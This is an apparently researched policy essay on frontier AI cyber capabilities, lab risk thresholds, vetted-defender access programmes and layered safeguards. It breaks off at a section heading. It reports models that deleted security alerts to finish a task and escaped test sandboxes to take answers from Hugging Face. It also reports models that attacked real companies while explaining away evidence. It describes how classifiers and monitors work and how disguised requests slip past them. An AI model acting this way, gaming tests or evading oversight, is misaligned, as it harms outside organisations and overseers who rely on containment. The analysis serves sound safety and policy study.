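Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares cyber risks with those from biological and similar weapons when it recommends how well laboratories should protect a dangerous model from theft. Google reasons that some threats from these weapons are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could do great damage, but the people it would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Powerful states might well want to steal a model with cyber capability, but automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the harm.

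These differences roughly cancel out, and Google recommends the same level of protection for both. The comparison therefore supports giving defenders access to cyber models, but it does not show that laboratories can guard those models less carefully.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain first if laboratories release the models carelessly. On this view, restricting release should protect people during the transition, and laboratories could relax the restrictions later.

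Attackers can benefit from these models before defenders do because software in use today already contains many old flaws. An attacker needs only one that works. Defenders have to find the flaw, repair it without breaking anything else and install the repair on every machine. Later, developers can run the same models on new code before they ship it, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to find. Developers also have the source code, and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it.

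The main precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and detects crashes. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now an important part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on widely used open-source programs.

However, fuzzers only find crashes, and the shortage of people who could write exploits gave defenders time to adapt. Mythos Preview writes exploits too, so the transition could be much harder this time.

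Fuzzing also left many flaws undetected. The video library FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it dating from 2010 that every fuzzer had missed. If each new generation of tools finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders may never run out of flaws to fix.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose defenders have repaired a share *d* of the flaws in a program, and an attacker finds *m* of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one of them still works is

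1 − *d*^*m*

If defenders have repaired 90% of flaws and an attacker finds ten, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is about 65%. If defenders have repaired 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders therefore have to repair nearly every flaw before a persistent attacker is likely to fail.

In practice, attackers and defenders who use similar models probably find similar flaws rather than random ones. Fort's small models, for example, recognised the flaw that Mythos Preview had found in FreeBSD. This overlap helps defenders once they have patched their systems, because an attacker with a comparable model will mostly find flaws that are already fixed. Until a patch arrives, the overlap puts them at greater risk, because somebody else may find the same flaw. In April, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

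Old devices are harder to protect. Some routers, medical machines and industrial controllers will never get another update, so better code in new products won't make them safer. They may even become easier to attack, since models can write exploits for old flaws that human experts never thought worth the effort.

The tests of exploit-writing give decent support to the fear that attackers could benefit first. The hope that defenders will eventually win rests mainly on the example of fuzzing. In February 2026, OpenAI also expected these abilities to spread quickly. It argued that helping defenders would be central in the medium term, and planned to keep investing in helping them and in hindering attackers.

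### How laboratories define the danger

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Its current version has two thresholds for cyber, High and Critical.

A model is classed as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

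The Critical level also has two alternative criteria. The model can either develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only "a high level desired goal".

Google has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before release, Google also considers whether other public models offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case one more model may add little risk. A release that was once unacceptable could therefore become acceptable after competitors release such models.

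The other companies' definitions vary, as these examples from January 2026 show.

| Company | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Meta (two of its three thresholds) | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, or exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can repair them |
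| Microsoft (its highest level) | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help experts carry out new attacks on hardened targets |

Most of these definitions leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as good security. It adds that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled groups such as state hackers, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework, which mentions experts, is an exception. This gap is awkward because Anthropic's patch study is much more informative about what a skilled group could do than about what beginners could do.

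Anthropic takes a different approach and, as of its August risk report, had no separate threshold for offensive cyber. In January, the Forum's list had included one for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July provides for regular risk reports. The August report rated four threats, which did not include offensive cyber: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk.

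Anthropic nevertheless keeps its Mythos models from the general public, so its strictest restrictions don't depend on a formal cyber rating. The company can therefore act without first proving that a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High, though OpenAI expected its models to do so soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High.

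OpenAI used three tests for this decision: capture-the-flag puzzles, attacks on known flaws in web software, and a set of simulated networks. It considered good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. It solved 12 of the 15 simulated networks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 attempts counted as solving a network. In a separate test by Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios.

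OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'".

OpenAI's later models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including those on isolated test environments and network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing down one of its own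 models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, citing Astra's scores on exploit tests and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI has published results for only a few targets. The rating may well be right, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement on whether those results meet the definition.

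A model with a Critical rating can still be released. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to offer the model to the public while limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a smaller group.

### A model acting without permission

The capability thresholds were mainly a response to people misusing a model. For Astra, OpenAI also planned for the possibility that the model would attack systems without permission and without any user wanting it to. Vetting customers does not prevent such an attack, because it can happen inside the laboratory before anyone else has access.

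A small warning had come in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts in one of the simulated networks that it could not at first finish the task. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The designers had not intended this to be possible.

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced so that it could measure their full ability. The models used a zero-day to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models seem to have acted only to pass the test.

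Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, including a Chinese model run on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the incident showed why every defender needs broad access to AI. The incident does show that AI is useful in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that defenders need the most restricted models, because Hugging Face managed without access to them.

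The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the roughly one hour it was available. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

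Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than model failures, but later changed its mind. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and partly to recklessness. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, because it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran the scenario.

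The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three original incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

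These incidents are good evidence that test results carry over to real systems, but they give less support to the idea of a capability threshold. OpenAI's models used zero-days, while the three Claude models in Anthropic's original report relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A model far below OpenAI's Critical level could do the same. To prevent such cases, a laboratory has to isolate and monitor weaker models too.

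### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research prototype and restricted access to it. It also paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and the main one resumed on 28 August. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

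Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models until the testers had agreed to new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before every test. Testers should also check that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet. Earlier prompts had only told it, incorrectly, that it had no internet access.

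Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. In later checks, its live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

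## Access programmes for vetted defenders

AI laboratories increasingly check who is asking for an exploit, because they can rarely tell from the request what it is for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme that gives vetted defenders a more capable model than the public gets, or blocks fewer of their requests. OpenAI started in February 2026 by admitting individuals who could prove their identity. Anthropic started in April with a few dozen organisations, most of which it had picked itself. Both programmes have since changed so much that a researcher working alone may now get more from Anthropic's than from OpenAI's.

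### Anthropic: Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners. Most were large technology companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google and NVIDIA, but the group included the bank JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

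Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in credits, so they could use the model for free at first. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers could not have paid for much of this work. Members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The case for choosing members by hand was that, if so, defenders had little time, and the organisations whose software everyone else depends on should get access first.

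On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

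Even then, the programme had only about 200 members. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. On that estimate, the programme reached at most one in 500 of them.

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. It returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but customers cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when users can steer the model directly. That seems right for exploits, but it is less reassuring about flaws, because a list of unrepaired flaws also helps an attacker. Anthropic says customers scan code they own, but anyone can copy an open-source program, so the product's safety depends a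 good deal on how well Anthropic enforces that limit.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic already had a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which was free to join and gave approved professionals fewer interruptions on the Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access and did not include Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic rebuilt it around three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on the early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

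| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
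| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. A company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does red-team work. An established testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent report or client reference, among other requirements.

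Applicants for the two higher tiers must also vouch for their own security measures, including background checks and control over the devices their staff use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access.

Anthropic forbids some uses at every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse, but organisations already exempt from record-keeping for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. This leaves a gap in oversight, though Anthropic presumably grants such exemptions to customers it knows well.

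Applicants can fail for reasons beyond their own conduct. Anthropic considers the laws they operate under and whether someone could force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on.

Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models, which favours organisations that joined early. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a new applicant for Specialized Access, and that Defense Access suits most such operators. A water company that joined Glasswing in June may therefore hold a higher tier than an identical one that applies today.

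### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

From the start, OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, let individuals verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals, and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. In April, OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers. The top tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.

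OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies on launch day, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. About a week later, it demonstrated the model to some 50 federal cyber specialists in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI also gave the model to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

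GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, which approved users may use to write exploits and test systems by attacking them.

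OpenAI reviews the applicant's identity, organisation and planned work. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. After approval, an organisation's administrators must switch on the relaxed safeguards for particular people or projects.

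### What a tier changes

In OpenAI's React example from May, GPT-5.5 refused a public user's request but produced a working exploit for a verified user. Either a separate safety system might flag the public user's conversation, or the model itself might decline and offer something safer. An access tier can remove one of these protections while leaving the other in place.

In August, OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains and getting past login checks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results.

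| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the outer safety system, but this made little difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of them. Only a model trained to refuse less made a large difference. A Blue member who needs an advanced exploit is therefore barely better off than the public. Blue may still be useful for everyday defence, since OpenAI chose requests that went well beyond it.

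One of OpenAI's published prompts from August asks for a tool that reads the cookies stored by a Mac user's browser without the usual permission prompt. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in, so thieves want them. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied; even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. The prompt gives no reason for wanting the tool and does not identify whose computer it is for. At the highest tier, OpenAI therefore relies much more on its earlier check of the customer than on the request itself.

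The specialised models are not better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Much of the benefit of GPT-5.6-Cyber was that it allowed more kinds of security work.

### Daybreak's limits for individuals

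What Blue is worth has shrunk as OpenAI has released stronger models. By the end of November, the tiers worked as follows.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
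| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few held Red as an exception. An independent researcher who applies today therefore gets the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI also announced in November that it was extending early access to Astra, through Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers, but this seems to be a limited trial that the general rules do not yet reflect.

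Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, starting with hand-picked partners and later opening access to verified individuals. Anyone with a paid account can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, the company's newest and strongest restricted model, with fewer blocks on defensive work. OpenAI mostly keeps such terms for organisations. Defense Access does not cover writing exploits for attack, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still stop some permitted work.

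### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits a user sets

OpenAI released its fourth security model of the year, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying "within the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The scope of a security test is the list of systems the tester has permission to attack. In July, OpenAI's models ignored such limits and broke into Hugging Face during a test.

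OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026). Each of the Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of the machine. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, like Astra, and says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

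OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot to test whether a model respects limits. The model gets a hard assignment in an environment where the supporting services are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, whether or not the model completes its task. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions of the kind it would use in practice, GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations.

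This is a large improvement, but a rare event becomes likely when customers run a model often enough. At 0.07% per run, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is

1 − 0.9993^*n*

which is about 50% for 1,000 runs. The zero recorded with safety instructions is harder to interpret. If the true rate were still 0.07%, OpenAI would need more than 4,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation. A few hundred clean runs would therefore show very little about whether the instructions had helped.

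How often a model attacks surrounding systems also depends heavily on the test set-up. In OpenAI's earlier test built from ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, ten times the rate of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on it, in the Honeypot test. Customers' networks will differ from both tests, so OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and review the model's actions. By default, it also accepts programming requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks.

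A model that stays within its scope protects outsiders from accidents, but not from a customer who lies about which systems they have permission to attack, so OpenAI still has to vet its customers.

### Google: the Fairwind Program

Google started later, in July, when Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as a less expensive alternative to large security models. Governments and trusted partners were to use it only through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws.

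The Fairwind Program, which opened on 2 September, paired CodeMender with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to The Hacker News, Google said it was already working with over 650 partners worldwide, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. That is about three times as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion.

Google gives priority to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, so an organisation that uses another company's cloud must first become a Google Cloud customer. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An admitted organisation may give access only to its own security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and it must track which employees use the model and how. Google DeepMind permits reverse engineering, malware analysis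 and authorised attack simulations if the purpose is defence or academic research.

Google prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them in Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and says the model is better than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws without human help. If so, defenders can get much of the benefit without a model that is equally good at attack. An organisation that wants to repair its own code may have little need for the exploits that OpenAI's Red tier provides.

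In late September, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, its leading general model, to vetted defenders first. Shao reports that Google offers them the model through Fairwind without cyber guardrails. Like the other two programmes, Fairwind therefore relies on checking and monitoring its members for safety, and no longer mainly on a model geared towards defence.

### A chosen few or many verified users

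The dispute over who should get these models was sharpest in April. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted this position with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations. But OpenAI's initial release was narrower than its statements suggested, because GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

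The great advantage of a small group is that a few software makers can protect a vast number of people. Microsoft's repairs to Windows, for instance, also protect organisations outside Glasswing. Members had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the first users already had a lot of work. A laboratory can also monitor 50 customers more closely than 50,000.

This works for shared software but much less well for how each organisation configures its systems. A badly configured router helped Astra break into Zero Energy, a hardened network, and no software maker could have fixed that with a patch. Somebody has to test each network separately. Many organisations also run programs written only for them, which outside partners have no reason to examine.

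Admitting many users by identity checks reaches more of these organisations, but identity is poor evidence of intent. A photo ID makes people easier to trace, which should deter casual misuse. A criminal can still use a stolen identity or recruit somebody with a clean record. North Koreans have taken remote jobs under false names, so a skilled state group could probably pass a simple check. The companies therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, and all three now do so in some form.

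Anthropic's approach seems better for the first weeks after a sudden jump in ability, because software makers could start work on shared flaws before anyone had built a reliable vetting system. The case for it weakens as rivals catch up. Excluding a defender then does less to stop attackers, who can use rival models, but still deprives the defender of the tool. Anthropic's move to open applications in October suggests it reached a similar view.

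### Who is left out

Independent researchers lose the most from rules written for organisations. One person can find a flaw that affects much of the web, as Lachlan Davidson did with React, and may need to write an exploit to show it is serious. Yet neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor OpenAI's Daybreak Red is normally open to individuals. A highly skilled tester who works alone cannot qualify for Anthropic's tier, but a two-person testing firm can if both people hold certificates.

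Small organisations may qualify for the basic tier but have nobody to run the model or deal with its findings. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Mythos on a client's behalf, as long as the client never prompts the model and receives only work that the firm's staff have reviewed. By December, it was also accepting applications for some defensive products that include the model. OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. A small hospital would probably find such a service more useful than direct access to a model.

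Foreign applicants face a further obstacle because the most powerful tiers belong to American companies and Anthropic's highest one involves the US government. A foreign bank with excellent security could still be rejected because of its country's laws. This caution is reasonable from Anthropic's point of view, because a government that can force a bank to hand over its access could use the model for espionage. But it leaves the bank's customers less protected through no fault of their own. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

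Even approved defenders complained that models refused their requests. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models by the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Gatekeepers with something to sell

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies, which help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners in both Glasswing and Fairwind. A rival outside these programmes may lose customers to the two firms even if its staff are just as good.

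The laboratories also have commercial reasons to care who gets access. The research firm Gartner forecast in September that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double this year to $51.3 billion, Shao reports, and OpenAI's new chief revenue officer comes from the security software business. A programme that presents a model as too dangerous for the public also makes it more attractive to companies that can afford it.

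This does not show that the restrictions are a sales tactic. Anthropic turned away most potential customers for Mythos Preview for six months and gave away many credits, which it probably would not have done if sales were its only aim. In August, it set up another fund, with $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. But free credits can also win future customers, and the companies' public criteria let them refuse or withdraw access largely as they see fit.

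Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might be best placed to run large projects of this kind in the medium term. Such a body could hear appeals and apply the same rules to applicants to every laboratory. For now, an organisation that one company rejects can only improve its application or try another company.

### Leaks

Every approved user is also a possible way in for someone who was not approved. Press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model. The potential harm depends on what outsiders obtain. Someone who borrows an account usually leaves records and can use the model only until the company notices and closes the account, while someone who steals the model's files can run it privately and indefinitely.

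Borrowed accounts become harder to prevent as a programme grows. If each member organisation had, for illustration, a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider into one of its accounts, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 40% with 50 members, about 87% with 200, and close to certain with 650. Whatever the true rate, any programme that admits thousands of users has to assume that outsiders will use some accounts.

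The companies have therefore tightened account security as they have admitted more people. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login. Anthropic requires members of its Defense Access tier to replace the digital keys that their programs use to reach the model at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting such keys on 15 December. A thief who copies one can now use it for up to a week, which is still long enough to write exploits, since Mythos Preview wrote its Windows exploits in less than a day.

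## Safeguards on models released to everyone

Vetting works only for a limited number of customers, and the laboratories also want to sell their strongest models to everyone else. On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards added. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating.

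Each company has therefore publicly released a model that can write exploits, and relies on several layers of safeguards to stop it from writing them for unvetted users.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account gives such a model a browser patch released that morning and asks for an exploit that works on the unpatched version. That person could be a penetration tester or a thief.

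Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further training in simulated working environments, meant to make Astra avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. Trained refusal stops people who ask openly, and it needs no extra system. But a user can disguise the request, and the disguise only has to fool the model that would write the exploit.

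If the model starts to answer, misuse classifiers can still stop it. Some of them examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. When OpenAI's classifiers detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check examines the content and either lets the answer continue or ends it. This can catch a harmful request that looks innocent. However, OpenAI must train these classifiers separately for every model, and users must wait during the check. SC Media reports that Fable 5 also has a two-stage check that begins with activations.

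Other classifiers read the conversation itself. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns a dangerous subject, such as cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the text with a list of forbidden kinds of help. For the general public, that list includes chained exploits and large-scale automated searches for flaws. Most conversations never reach the slower model, which presumably saves a lot of money.

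OpenAI blocks the answer at this point, but Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model and tells the user, so someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for this when Fable 5 came out and had switched to Opus 5 by August.

With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 wrote two Firefox exploits in Anthropic's study of patches, so Axios overstated its limits in reporting that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Handing these requests to Opus 4.8 still reduces what an attacker can get, and Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own. But the substitute's safeguards matter more each time Anthropic switches to a stronger substitute.

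OpenAI also rates accounts, because one blocked request is weak evidence about its sender. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can trigger a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, invite the user to apply for verified access, or restrict, suspend, or ban the account. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of the dual-use work it normally allows.

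Account ratings can detect repeated requests that a check on single messages would miss. They also flag defenders, whose work involves asking for the same things repeatedly, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ratings are a "coarse tool". Banning a company's account can also cut off thousands of innocent people who use its product. OpenAI lets such companies label requests by end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

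Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days, so a later review can connect requests that looked harmless separately. This helps most against long campaigns. It may come too late to stop someone who is using a browser patch to develop an exploit, because the exploit can be ready within hours and the user would still have it after being banned.

The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same disguise gets past all three, one in ten still gets through. A real system's rate lies between these extremes, and testers can only find it by attacking the whole system. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

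### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block |
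| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some of the prohibited work has legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could hide from their security software. Anthropic blocks such work anyway because it thinks attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do.

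The third row results from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company accepted the extra false alarms so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

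At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a hand-over for any reason, including biology. Attackers probably account for a much smaller share of sessions, so even an excellent classifier will mostly interrupt honest users. Suppose that 1,000 of every million sessions are malicious and that the classifiers catch them all. If 5% of sessions trigger a hand-over, 49,000 of those 50,000 hand-overs, or 98%, affect people who meant no harm.

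### Finding flaws with Fable 5.1

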